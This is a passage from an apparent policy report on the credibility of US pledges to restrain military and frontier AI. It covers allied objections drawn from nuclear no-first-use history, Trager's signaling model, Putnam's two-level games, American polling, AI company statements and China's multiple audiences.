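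*‘No First Use’ Nuclear Policy Proposal Assailed by U.S. Cabinet Officials, Allies* (Sonne, Lubold and Lee, 2016) reported that cabinet officials as well as allies opposed a no-first-use pledge. By September, Obama seemed likely to drop the idea after his advisers argued that it could undermine allies and embolden Russia and China, according to *Obama Unlikely to Vow No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Sanger and Broad, 2016). Because he also faced opposition at home, it is impossible to say whether allied objections alone would have stopped him.

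Before taking office in 2021, Joe Biden had supported a "sole purpose" declaration, which would state that the United States has nuclear weapons only to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against one. Some analysts consider this the same as no first use, while others think it would leave room to strike first in extreme cases, for instance if an adversary were about to launch.

In autumn 2021, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia lobbied the Biden administration against a shift to "no first use" of nuclear weapons (Sevastopulo, 2021, *Allies lobby Biden to prevent shift to 'no first use'*). They did most of this in private, partly through a survey that the administration had sent to allies. *The US "Sole Purpose" Debate* (Arndt, Horovitz and Wachs, 2021) identifies two officials who objected in public. Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, said that his country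 was "not in favour of that change of doctrine", and Estonia's envoy to NATO wanted to keep the existing posture.

By December American officials had assured allies that the United States would not pledge no first use, and were considering weaker wording. One version would have stated that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter existential threats, whether nuclear or not. An allied official told reporters that many allies were "not reassured" even by this version. It had lost much of the restraint that a rival might have valued and still hadn't satisfied the allies.

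The administration published its decision in October 2022. It had considered both no first use and sole purpose, and concluded that they "would result in an unacceptable level of risk" because of the non-nuclear weapons that competitors were developing (Congressional Research Service, *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*). The text, reproduced in *The United States has published its Nuclear Declaratory Policy* (2022), lists the perspectives of allies and partners among the factors that shape declaratory policy, and describes some of these countries as particularly vulnerable. Sole purpose remained a goal, but a Pentagon official named Johnson said the threat of non-nuclear attacks on allies had prevented the administration from adopting it for the time being (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy*).

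Russia had invaded Ukraine eight months earlier, so the allies' influence is again hard to isolate. Still, the final text adopted an argument that suits exposed allies. A small country next to a stronger army benefits if that army's commanders fear that an ordinary invasion could bring a nuclear reply. A US promise never to use nuclear weapons first would remove that fear. But the small country would lose little from a US promise not to use them against states that have none.

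The rival might not have given anything in return. Brad Roberts, who ran nuclear policy at the Pentagon under Obama, told a congressional commission in June 2021 that China would welcome a pledge of no first use but wouldn't believe it or make significant changes to its own forces. If so, the United States would have upset its allies for nothing. By the logic of discipline, the allies' displeasure should have made the pledge more believable, but only if the displeasure lasted. Chinese officials could expect Washington to tell Tokyo in private that the pledge changed nothing, in which case the United States would lose little by making it.

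### Did officials exaggerate the allies' objections?

Allied governments were never unanimous about no first use. In 1998 Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister, proposed that NATO consider such a policy, and the Dutch parliament and Canada's foreign minister wanted the alliance to review its nuclear policy. The United States, Britain and France rejected Fischer's proposal. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and would face pressure to match an American pledge, so their objections may have had as much to do with their own doctrine as with their trust in Washington.

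The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Japan Is Not an Obstacle to a US “No-First-Use” Policy* (2021) makes the most sustained case that officials overstated how badly Japan would react to the pledge. Roberts had called the option of first use a necessary "non-proliferation measure", since without it Japan might build its own bomb. The Union's researchers replied that this fear rested on confidential conversations with perhaps 15 to 20 Japanese officials at any one time. Shinzo Abe, prime minister during the 2016 review, later denied telling the Americans that he opposed the pledge.

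They also drew on two secret Japanese government studies. One, finished in 1970, found that Japan could overcome most of the technical obstacles to a bomb but that a bomb wouldn't make it safer. The other, from 1995, considered a worst case in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty collapsed, other countries went nuclear and the alliance with the United States broke down. Even then, its analysts doubted that a trading nation would gain anything from its own nuclear weapons. If losing the alliance wouldn't lead Japan to build a bomb, a change in American wording seems unlikely to do so.

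The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns for no first use, and the studies were decades old when it used them, but they are still strong evidence against the most dramatic prediction. They don't show that Japanese officials would have been content with a pledge. In earlier work based on interviews and the 1995 study, the Union (2019) found that Japanese doubts about American protection long predate the debate over declaratory policy. If so, a pledge would add to an existing worry, and withholding the pledge wouldn't remove it.

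The archives also show that an ally's public position can mislead a drafter. China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964 and promised never to use one first. Three months later Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told the US defence secretary that he expected immediate American nuclear retaliation if China and Japan went to war, according to documents described in The Japan Times' *Stick to nonnuclear policy* (2008). Evidently he still felt he needed that protection despite China's promise. In 1967 Sato announced that Japan would not make, possess or admit nuclear weapons, and he later signed a secret agreement allowing the Americans to bring them back to Okinawa if necessary. His public statements alone would have led a drafter to think that Japan wanted less from the American arsenal than it did.

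Surveys suggest that publics support nuclear threats less than their officials do. In *Under the Umbrella*, Allison reports an experiment in which 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans read realistic alerts about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. Support for nuclear retaliation was low in all three countries, but higher if North Korea had used a nuclear weapon first. *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma* (2024), based on a survey in Australia, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, found fears of both abandonment and entrapment.

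Suh (2025), in *Reassuring allies in times of crisis*, tested what reassures people during a crisis. South Koreans felt safer from a North Korean attack after American statements of support and after American military signals, whether conventional or nuclear. American diplomatic proposals to North Korea had no similar effect. This doesn't show that such proposals frighten an ally's public, but an allied government shouldn't expect them to make its public feel safer. A drafter could pair the pledge with a statement of support for the ally or the announcement of a military exercise.

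Allies also react to each other. A survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described in The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026), found that strategic elites in Japan and South Korea remain sceptical about acquiring nuclear weapons. But support in either country could rise quickly if the other went first, possibly by more than if the United States withdrew some of its troops. A pledge that most allies can accept may therefore still lead others to want nuclear weapons if it pushes one ally to acquire them.

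The evidence that a declaration would make an ally build its own bomb is weak. There is much better evidence that its officials would lose confidence, lobby hard in private and want something in return.

### How support for an ally can convince an adversary

So far the ally has been someone to placate, but an ally's reaction can also tell a rival whether to believe a statement. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, modelled a patron that promises to support a weaker state, the protégé, in a dispute with an adversary. Talk is free in the model, and the promise can still convince the adversary. The events run in this order:

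1. The patron says whether it would support the protégé.
2. The protégé demands a better settlement from the adversary, or asks for no change.
3. The adversary accepts or refuses.
4. If the adversary refuses, the protégé fights or backs down.
5. If the protégé fights, the patron joins in or leaves it to fight alone.

Only the patron knows whether it would fight, and only the adversary knows how determined it is. The protégé would rather fight than accept the existing situation, but only if it had help.

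Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 in total and the protégé now holds 0.7. The protégé would win a war three times in four with the patron's help and three times in ten without it. Fighting would subtract 0.2 from the payoff of a patron willing to fight. The adversary is equally likely to give way or to fight. Most of these figures come from an illustration by Trager, but the three in ten and the equal odds are added here. If the protégé believes it has the patron's support, it demands the whole territory.

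A bluffing patron then has an even chance of seeing its protégé win everything without a war or fight alone. On average this gives the patron 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, less than the 0.7 it gets by admitting that it won't help. A sincere patron gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.2) = 0.775 by promising support, so it makes the promise. The adversary can believe the promise because a bluffing patron would risk leaving its protégé to fight alone.

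With these figures, the promise is informative only when the chance that the adversary will fight is between about 43 and 67 per cent. If the chance is 30 per cent, bluffing has a payoff of 0.79 and every patron promises support. If it is 80 per cent, a sincere patron gets only 0.64 from promising and prefers to keep quiet.

Trager's model gives two general conditions for a patron's promise of support to carry information. First, the promise must make war more likely by emboldening the protégé. A patron so strong that any adversary would give way runs no risk by promising support, so its promises carry no information, and a patron too weak to embolden the protégé can't signal either. Second, the interests of patron and protégé must be close enough that the patron would rather keep the existing situation than see its protégé fight alone. Britain might have wanted Belgium to resist an invasion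 even without British help, because an enemy in Belgium could threaten Britain, so Belgium could not take a British promise at face value. The same problem arises when the protégé would do well in a war by itself. If it would win half the time alone, the patron gets 0.75 from bluffing, so it bluffs.

Trager found officials reasoning this way in 1938 and 1939. British planners wrote that a pact might encourage Poland to be intransigent and so bring on a war before Britain was ready. Hitler argued in August 1939 that Britain wouldn't defend Poland, because Poland would have been more "cocky" if it had real British backing. Britain declared war in September. Trager attributes Hitler's misreading to Britain's equivocal support, which both the Poles and the Germans noticed. He cautions that nobody had yet tested the model's central predictions statistically.

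### What this implies for a promise to hold back

Trager didn't examine pledges of restraint, and the rest of this argument is inferred from his model. The closest case in the model is a patron admitting that it won't help its protégé, which the adversary can also believe. If a patron that meant to fight said it wouldn't, its payoff would be 0.7 instead of 0.775, because its protégé would stop pressing for more. In 1938 the Czechs believed Britain when it signalled that it wouldn't go to war for them, and they gave up the Sudetenland.

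If the United States declared that it would not use autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan, Taiwanese leaders who believed this would expect less effective help and would probably bargain more cautiously with Beijing. A US government that secretly planned to use the weapons would have made its partner more cautious for no reason. Chinese officials could therefore give the declaration some weight. This is an example of the mutual discipline described in the previous section, with the ally's changed behavior as the penalty for lying.

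A US declaration of restraint may not persuade China if Washington thinks Taiwan is too bold. Washington may then want to make Taiwan more timid, and would make the declaration whether or not it meant to honor it. This is the case in which the adversary is very likely to fight and a patron that would help its ally hides that it would. American officials have long been careful not to encourage Taiwanese independence, so Chinese analysts could not easily rule out that motive. The declaration would be more persuasive if it covered an ally that Washington wanted to be confident, such as Estonia.

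The ally may also buy its own autonomous weapons instead of becoming cautious, a response that Trager's model leaves out. As discussed in the previous section, the rival would then have less to gain from holding back.

Private reassurance is a third difficulty. In one extension of Trager's model, the adversary infers what the patron has privately promised from the protégé's behaviour. A rival could watch allies in the same way after a public pledge. If an ally neither complains nor changes its plans, the rival may suspect that Washington has told it to ignore the pledge. The drafter would welcome a calm ally, but that calm could make the pledge less credible unless the ally has another reason for it, such as new air defences.

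The United States could try to reassure both its allies and its rival by pledging restraint unless the rival attacks an ally, but the rival might not believe the condition. Trager found that a patron couldn't credibly make its defense of a protégé depend on the protégé's good behavior, at least in a single crisis that ends in decisive victory or defeat. Once war began, the patron would care about who won, whoever had started it. By the same logic, a rival might expect the United States to abandon its restraint whenever an ally was losing, even in a war the ally had provoked. Concern for its reputation might lead Washington to keep its pledge.

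### What allies stand to lose from restraint on AI

An ally of the leading AI power can hope for better intelligence, quicker missile defence, stronger protection against hackers, large numbers of uncrewed weapons to make up for a shortage of soldiers, and access to the best models for its companies. Treaties don't guarantee most of these benefits, so allies have fewer commitments to cite when they fear losing them than they did with nuclear protection.

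A pledge to limit military autonomy would worry the allies with the least time or space to defend themselves. If missiles could reach a capital within minutes, its government may think that waiting for a person to approve each interception would cost lives. A country on NATO's eastern border might expect an attacker to jam the links between drones and their operators, so that drones that can't fire without permission would be useless. Broadly, these same governments had the most to lose from a pledge not to answer non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. A limit on the use of AI in launching nuclear weapons wouldn't cause either problem and should be much easier for them to accept.

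The same pledge could please an ally that hosts American bases, because a mistake by an American system could make that ally a target. Its government might mention this fear of entrapment only in private, because complaining about American recklessness is awkward for a country that depends on American protection.

For a pledge to slow frontier AI, the loss would come later and be harder to measure. An ally would ask whether China would catch up, and what the United States could then do in a war. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a slowdown looks manageable because the American advantage comes from having about nine times China's computing power, rather than from a research lead of a few months. More computing power allows more AI systems to work in the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. Parrack also considers cases where export controls fail,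 or where China pools its computing power while American companies can't. If the argument is right, allies should worry less about a slower pace of training than about a deal that relaxes controls on chips. Xi came to Washington in September wanting looser controls, so an ally could reasonably ask whether the pledge and the chip controls were part of the same bargain.

Some allies may fear exclusion more than abandonment. If Washington and Beijing set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, Tokyo, Seoul and London would have to learn about incidents from somebody else. This fear doesn't exactly match either of the two Snyder describes, abandonment and entrapment, and Washington could easily address it by promising to pass on the alerts.

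### What allied governments have said about American AI restraint

There is little direct evidence of how allies react to such pledges. It is hard to find a public statement from 2025 or 2026 in which the government of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or a NATO member reacts to American restraint on military or frontier AI. They may have commented in places that get little international coverage, and private objections might not surface for years. The United States has also given them little to react to, because it has made no broad pledge with a clear limit.

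US allies' behaviour around the summits between Trump and Xi is only indirect evidence of how they would react to a pledge made to a rival. Before Xi came to Washington in September 2026, the United States repeated its defence commitments to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Afterwards Trump telephoned Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, who described his account of the talks as fairly detailed. According to The Straits Times' *PM Takaichi says Japan, US agree to collaborate on various issues* (2026), she called Japan and the United States "allies with the highest mutual trust" and said that they would work together on China, including on economic security.

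Ríos (2026), in *Japón ante el nuevo entendimiento entre Trump y Xi*, interprets the call less optimistically, as a sign that Tokyo needed to hear from Trump himself what had happened in Washington. He thinks the summit raised doubts about the American commitment to Taiwan, and a more awkward question for Japan, whose relations with China had worsened while the United States was trying to stabilize its own. His analysis is about the whole relationship and can't show how Japan would respond to an AI pledge.

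The same thing happened in November, when Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). After talks with Xi and Vladimir Putin, Trump briefed Takaichi for 20 minutes and reaffirmed the alliance, according to Japan Today's *Trump briefs Takaichi on trilateral summit with Xi, Putin*. Washington evidently thinks Tokyo needs prompt reassurance after US dealings with Beijing. The calls also gave Trump a chance to explain away anything he had agreed to, and Chinese officials know this.

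European governments have been more outspoken about frontier AI in general. The mostly European leaders who urged binding safety measures in September wanted more restraint, so they probably wouldn't all treat an American slowdown as abandonment. But they wanted rules for everyone, and might feel differently about an American promise that China didn't match. A government's wish for safer frontier models also doesn't show how it feels about limits on drones.

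A drafter therefore shouldn't infer consent from the absence of complaints, since allies also did most of their lobbying over nuclear policy in private.

### Questions to put to each ally before the announcement

A drafter can get better information by asking each ally separately, before the text is fixed, and by asking about actions instead of feelings.

1. Which attack on your country do you expect us to stop with the capability we are offering to limit? An ally that can't name one may still be upset, but a statement of support might be enough to calm it.
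2. What would you build, buy or ask us for if we made this pledge tomorrow? This gives the drafter a rough value for the ally's reaction, and separates a government that would hedge from one that would grumble.
3. Are you more worried that we would hold back in a war or that our systems would start one?
4. Who else in your government, parliament and armed forces shares this view, and would you state it publicly? The Japanese objections to no first use may have come from fewer than two dozen people.
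5. Would the pledge put pressure on your own forces or companies to do the same? If so, the objection may have little to do with American protection.
6. What would you do if a neighbouring ally responded by arming itself?
7. What would you need to see at the same time, such as an exercise, a deployment or access to our models? Ask what would reassure the public as well as the defence ministry.
8. What would the rival have to give up for you to support the pledge?
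9. If the rival asks you whether we mean it, what will you say? An ally that would answer "not really" could undo the pledge with one remark, and a drafter who needs to promise it exceptions in private should probably change the public text instead.

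## Checking what legislators, voters and AI companies will support

After dealing with its allies' objections, a government still has to carry out its pledge, which requires help from people at home who never agreed to it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described a leader in this position as playing at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at the international table, and legislators, ministries, interest groups and political advisers sit at the domestic one. The leader can talk a little differently at each table, but people at either one can wreck the single policy they are all discussing.

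Putnam's main case is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. West Germany promised extra public spending worth 1 per cent of its national income, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. A minority inside each government already wanted the promised policy, and foreign pressure helped that minority win, although each promise looked like a concession to foreigners. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, posed as reluctant and "let himself be pushed" into spending he privately favoured.

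A leader's win-set is the set of agreements that the leader could get enough people at home to accept. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader decides to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which the leader means to keep it but can't win enough support for it at home. Eisaku Sato, for example, promised President Richard Nixon that Japan would restrain its textile exports, and then could not deliver.

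The earlier distinction between restrained and racing governments was only about what each government wants. A restrained government that loses the argument at home will behave like a racing one, so its rival has to allow for both possibilities.

### A range on a scale of ten

Suppose that 0 means no restraint on AI and 10 means a complete halt. A rival state values pledges of 4 or more, and the leader's legislature will fund up to 6, so pledges from 4 to 6 are possible. If company lobbying lowers the legislature's limit to 3, the rival will not believe a pledge of 5, even if it is quite sure the leader is sincere, because it expects the legislature to fund only 3.

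In practice the rival has to guess where the ceiling is. In the first section's example, the rival held back only if it was more than 75 per cent sure of real restraint. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the leader means the pledge and 80 per cent sure that the legislature will fund it. If the two are independent, the chance of real restraint is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, and the rival keeps racing. A smaller pledge that the legislature is 95 per cent likely to fund raises the chance to about 86 per cent. The smaller pledge is worth less to the rival, which may therefore want to be surer of it, but 86 per cent would meet even a threshold of 80 per cent.

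Some evidence suggests that foreign governments reason this way about threats. In *Statements of Resolve*, McManus (2017) combined a statistical study of American presidents' statements with three Cold War cases and found that firm statements moved adversaries only when the president had the military and political ability to follow through. Her measures of political ability included the president's popularity and the hawkishness of those who could block him. Hawkishness should have the opposite effect on promises of restraint, since hawks who would help a president carry out a threat would resist holding back.

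The one advantage of a low ceiling is that a leader who can show the legislature will never go above 4 has a good reason to refuse a rival's demand for 6. Carter's negotiators told Panama several times that any new canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But the same argument makes the rival wonder whether the legislature will accept even 4. Putnam advises convincing the other side that the proposed deal is certain to pass and that anything more generous would fail. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Robert Byrd, a leading senator, to explain the politics of oil to Schmidt. A president planning an AI pledge could send senators from both parties to Beijing, and Chinese officials would probably learn more about the ceiling from them than from any White House assurance.

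Disagreement at home can widen the range of agreements a government could get approved. Putnam imagines two possible agreements, A and B, where 45 per cent of people would accept only A, 45 per cent would accept only B, and 10 per cent would accept either. Each agreement then has 55 per cent support against having no agreement at all. If 90 per cent would accept only A, B has no chance. For AI, A might be a limit on weapons and B a limit on training frontier models. A country split between people worried about war and people worried about losing control of the technology can offer a rival either limit, whereas a country united behind one of them has less room to negotiate.

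That arithmetic applies when people disagree about which limits matter. If they all want the same thing and differ only in how much risk to take for it, as hawks and doves do over arms cuts, Putnam expects division to make agreement harder. Opinion on AI seems to involve both kinds of disagreement.

### Why a declaration that needs no vote still needs a legislature

A president can announce restraint without asking the Senate to ratify anything. Putnam uses "ratification" more broadly, to mean any domestic decision a promise needs before it takes effect, including decisions by agencies and interest groups. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government agreed with foreign lenders, ratification has failed even though nobody voted.

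The most obvious way for legislators to frustrate a president's declaration is through the budget. In January 2009 President Barack Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay prison within a year. Congress refused the money and later barred transfers of prisoners to the United States, and the prison stayed open. Legislators can also fund something that a president has given up. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review cancelled a planned nuclear cruise missile for the navy, but Congress kept funding it. Congress could do the same with an autonomous weapon that a president had renounced.

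Procurement makes a pledge harder to keep over time. Suppose a government promises that a person will approve every strike, while its armed forces are buying thousands of drones designed to work when an enemy jams their radio links. The government can keep the promise in peacetime, but in a war its commanders would have weapons that are useful mainly if they break it. Foreign analysts can read the contracts and are likely to trust them more than the promise.

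Regulation matters most for frontier AI because private companies train the leading American models. A president who promises to slow that work needs legal power to make the companies comply. Without a new statute, the president has to rely on agencies' existing powers, which companies can challenge in court and a successor can use differently.

Executive action can still be enough to keep a promise. Congress had blocked Carter's attempts to free oil prices, so in April 1979 he ordered a gradual schedule on his own authority. It ran to October 1981, which put off the painful part until after an election. Putnam reports that the leaders at Bonn eventually kept virtually every promise.

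### The armed forces as a domestic audience

Officers hear a declaration of restraint as an instruction and compare it with existing doctrine. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. American officers could therefore accept a pledge to keep humans responsible for the use of force without changing anything, and a rival that knows the directive will learn little from the pledge. A promise that a person will approve every shot would require rewriting the directive, retraining units and redesigning some weapons, so officers would have reasons to resist it.

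In one of Putnam's examples, Japan's military had something close to a veto over the 1930 London Naval Treaty, which limited the size of fleets, because the prevailing reading of the constitution gave it a special role in ratification. The government got the treaty ratified over the naval staff's objections. That November a nationalist gunman shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, and opponents of the treaty later forced many of its supporters out of the navy. By the end of 1936 Japan had left the system of naval limits, so the formal ratification had been a poor guide to how long the pledge would last.

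Drafters therefore need to consult the military, but they shouldn't let each service write its own clause. Putnam notes that the group that cares most about an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the American Defense Department cared most about sea lanes, and the Interior Department cared most about seabed mining. If each group sets the national position on its own issue, the package becomes unacceptable to other countries. An AI declaration written this way would exempt the air force's drones, the navy's missile defences and the intelligence agencies' models, and might end up restricting nothing.

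### What American voters will accept

Polls from September 2026 suggest that American voters would accept considerable restraint. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults that began the day Trump and Xi met in Washington. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but 54 per cent of them said "too quickly". *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

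Other polls that month had similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

None of these questions mentioned a possible downside of restraint. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll that did. Although 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down if the United States might fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. In a Pew survey described in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026), more than a third of Americans already regarded China as the leader.

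So the ceiling on the scale of ten depends on what China does. A Congress that would fund a 6 if China matched it might stop at 3 if the United States acted alone. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. A leader brings home something that domestic politics could never have produced, and some opponents change sides without changing their preferences. At Bonn, the promise of more export jobs made higher oil prices easier to accept. Here, Chinese restraint would make American restraint easier to accept.

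Voters' feelings about China also limit how a president can present a pledge. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) found that 28 per cent of Americans considered China an enemy and another 32 per cent considered it unfriendly. Putnam expects foreign pressure to backfire more often when it comes from a country that people see as an adversary, so public Chinese demands for American restraint could make it harder to get. But Kafura's *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (2026) reports that more than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, support cooperation and engagement with China, so unfriendly feelings evidently don't rule out support for a deal.

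In Labow's survey, 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57 per cent thought he had handled it poorly, seven points more than in March. An unpopular president usually has trouble getting domestic support for his commitments. But many of Trump's critics on AI want more regulation, and would presumably support a pledge he made even if they gave him no credit for it.

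In this case the leader seems to have been more reluctant than the public. Putnam found the same thing in Europe in 1987, when voters were more willing than their governments to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's proposals to remove nuclear missiles. A leader can refuse a deal that the public would accept, and has a reason to do so if the deal would break up his coalition. President Woodrow Wilson could probably have won ratification of the Versailles Treaty in 1919 by accepting some reservations, but he refused. Chinese analysts who read the American polls in September could reasonably have concluded that the obstacle to a pledge was Trump and his supporters, and that the next president might face less opposition.

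The UMass survey also shows restraint coming from people who aren't thinking about the rival. Sixty-five per cent of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and Republicans opposed one by 52 per cent to 18. Reasons for opposing one included the use of water and other resources, disruption, utility bills and distrust of AI. If enough towns refuse, American companies will have less computing power, or will have to build it elsewhere, whatever the president has declared. A rival could count the data centres but could not treat the shortfall as a promise, because the same towns might change their minds if electricity became cheaper.

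Voters' support for a pledge also has to last. The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027 and will write the budgets for any pledge made this winter, so a drafter needs to ask its members what they will support rather than rely on their predecessors or on September's polls.

### AI companies as listeners and speakers

AI companies react to a pledge, and foreign governments also use the companies' own statements to judge it. In 2026, leaders and employees of American AI companies disagreed in public, which left foreign governments with conflicting statements to interpret.

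More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a 28 July open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 23 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that "no leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone". Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid sharing of incident reports. He also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

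Altman's remark matters to a rival because companies often argue that competition leaves them no choice. If a leading laboratory can slow down voluntarily, a government's claim that it could never get its companies to slow down is less convincing. But Altman did not bind OpenAI to anything, and outsiders would struggle to check how much it had slowed.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, interviewed by NBC News the same week, disagreed with the two chief executives about what the industry needs. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training runs, but it rejects a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that established companies were asking for rules that would protect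 them from competitors.

The charge can't be dismissed. Roytburg pointed out that a few well-funded companies could meet extensive testing requirements most easily, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models. A company that cared only about its market share might therefore ask for the same law, so a rival can't infer much from the request about whether Amodei is sincere. The rival can infer that Anthropic would probably not fight the law, which is more useful for working out the ceiling.

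The employees' letter is harder to explain as self-interest. Many signers presumably own shares or options in their companies, and those could lose value if the pace slowed. Signing may also annoy their employers. But 1,100 employees can't commit their companies, and a rival doesn't know how many of the signers' colleagues chose not to sign.

When the industry is split like this, how a rival should read a government pledge depends on whether the pledge relies on companies to comply voluntarily. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI would hold back to 5 on the scale while Meta stays at 1. If Meta is close enough to the front to take over the lead, the rival still faces an American competitor that is barely slowing, and should rate a voluntary national pledge at little more than 1. The companies that hold back also lose customers to Meta, so they may not stay at 5 for long. A law that applies to every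 company avoids this problem, but it gives Meta and others a reason to lobby against it, which lowers the ceiling.

The split among the leading companies could help in two ways. A rival may find a law more plausible if some of the strongest companies want it, since legislators can't then say that the whole industry will collapse. Companies that obey a limit also have a motive to report competitors that don't. The rival could expect companies to help each other hide violations if they had all opposed the pledge, and might ask whether the limit was too loose to constrain them if they had all supported it.

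Some companies take part in the domestic politics of more than one country. Putnam's example is a mining company that the governments at home and abroad both consult about the same concession. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied Washington for permission to sell its H20 chips in China, where it also had customers. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called fears about AI overblown, he had a stake in how both governments saw the AI race. An American drafter should assume that what the White House tells such a company about a pledge may reach Beijing, and that Beijing's reaction may shape the company's lobbying in Washington.

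### How talk of winning the race sounds abroad

In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race*. In the opening message, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, signed by Sacks and other officials, compared the contest to the space race and said the United States and its allies had to win it.

At home, the plan promises investors fewer regulations and faster permits for data centres, and tells voters that workers will benefit. A Chinese official reading the same plan would find tighter enforcement of chip export controls and a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan also proposes research on controlling and understanding AI systems, and government testing of frontier models for national security dangers. Those proposals would interest a government looking for signs of restraint,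 but anyone who read only the title would miss them.

Three days after the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China had scheduled the conference long before, so Li wasn't simply replying, but the plan made it easier for him to present China as the country that wanted to share. China launched the organisation a year later.

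Putnam calls it reverberation when pressure or statements from abroad shift the political balance inside another country. In 1978 a German supporter of higher spending called foreign pressure a useful "tailwind". Race language can likewise help opponents of restraint. A Chinese general who wants a larger budget for military AI can quote an American document as evidence that the United States intends to dominate, and an official who argues for caution has to explain it away. It is hard to know how often this happens in a system as closed as China's. Putnam thought that positive reverberation was more common than negative, partly because governments avoid public pressure when they can see it will backfire. That reasoning doesn't apply to race language, because the speaker is addressing voters and investors and may not be thinking about the effect in Beijing.

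Language like this gives Chinese officials some evidence that a government is racing, but it isn't decisive. A racing government would certainly talk this way, and some restrained governments would not. However, a government planning modest restraint might also do so, to protect itself from hawks before making a deal. Trump's UN speech, which followed Bessent's offer to China, may have been an example.

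Race language makes later restraint harder at home, whatever the speaker intended. Putnam observes that leaders who rally their own side, for instance by warning of a "missile gap", can change people's attitudes in ways they can't reverse, and then struggle to get a compromise accepted. Investors who have put money into data centres on the promise of a race would also lose from a pledge. The polls can't show whether Republican voters want to stay ahead of China partly because they have heard for years that the United States must win, or whether leaders were repeating what those voters already thought.

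A drafter who expects a pledge within a year or two should look at the current slogans first. "Lead safely" is compatible with accepting a limit, but a leader who has promised dominance will have to explain why any restraint isn't losing.

### China's several audiences

China's leaders speak to several groups that want to hear different things, even though they don't face a Senate. *Rebranding China* (Pu, 2019) found that the country sends contradictory signals about its standing in the world, sometimes claiming to be a great power and sometimes insisting that it is a developing country.

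In November 2015, many in the Chinese elite celebrated when the International Monetary Fund promoted their currency to the same group as the dollar and the euro. Days later, at the Paris climate conference, Chinese officials stressed that hundreds of millions of their people were still very poor. In 2014, when World Bank figures suggested that China was about to become the largest economy by purchasing power, the national statistics office distanced itself from the result and state media played it down. At the 2017 Communist Party congress, Xi called China a great or strong power 26 times, but he also said that its status as the largest developing country had not changed.

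*Rebranding China* divides China's audiences into the Chinese public, neighbouring countries, the global South and the West. The Chinese public wants to hear that the country has risen, but foreign governments that believe this may ask China to pay more or accept stricter limits. Pu says Chinese leaders worry about this "over-recognition". He thinks domestic politics mainly drives the search for status. He also argues that some of the contradictions in China's messages come from real disagreement among officials and scholars about what its role should be, so foreign analysts shouldn't assume that every contradiction is a deliberate trick.

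Pu didn't write about AI restraint, but his account suggests why China would find it difficult to make a precise pledge. A promise to hold back implies that China has something dangerous enough to hold back. That message suits a great power addressing its own citizens, but it conflicts with the claim, made to developing countries, that rich states use safety rules to keep others from advanced technology. A general principle such as human control avoids the conflict because it presents China to its citizens as a responsible great power without implying any restriction on the other members of the new AI organisation.

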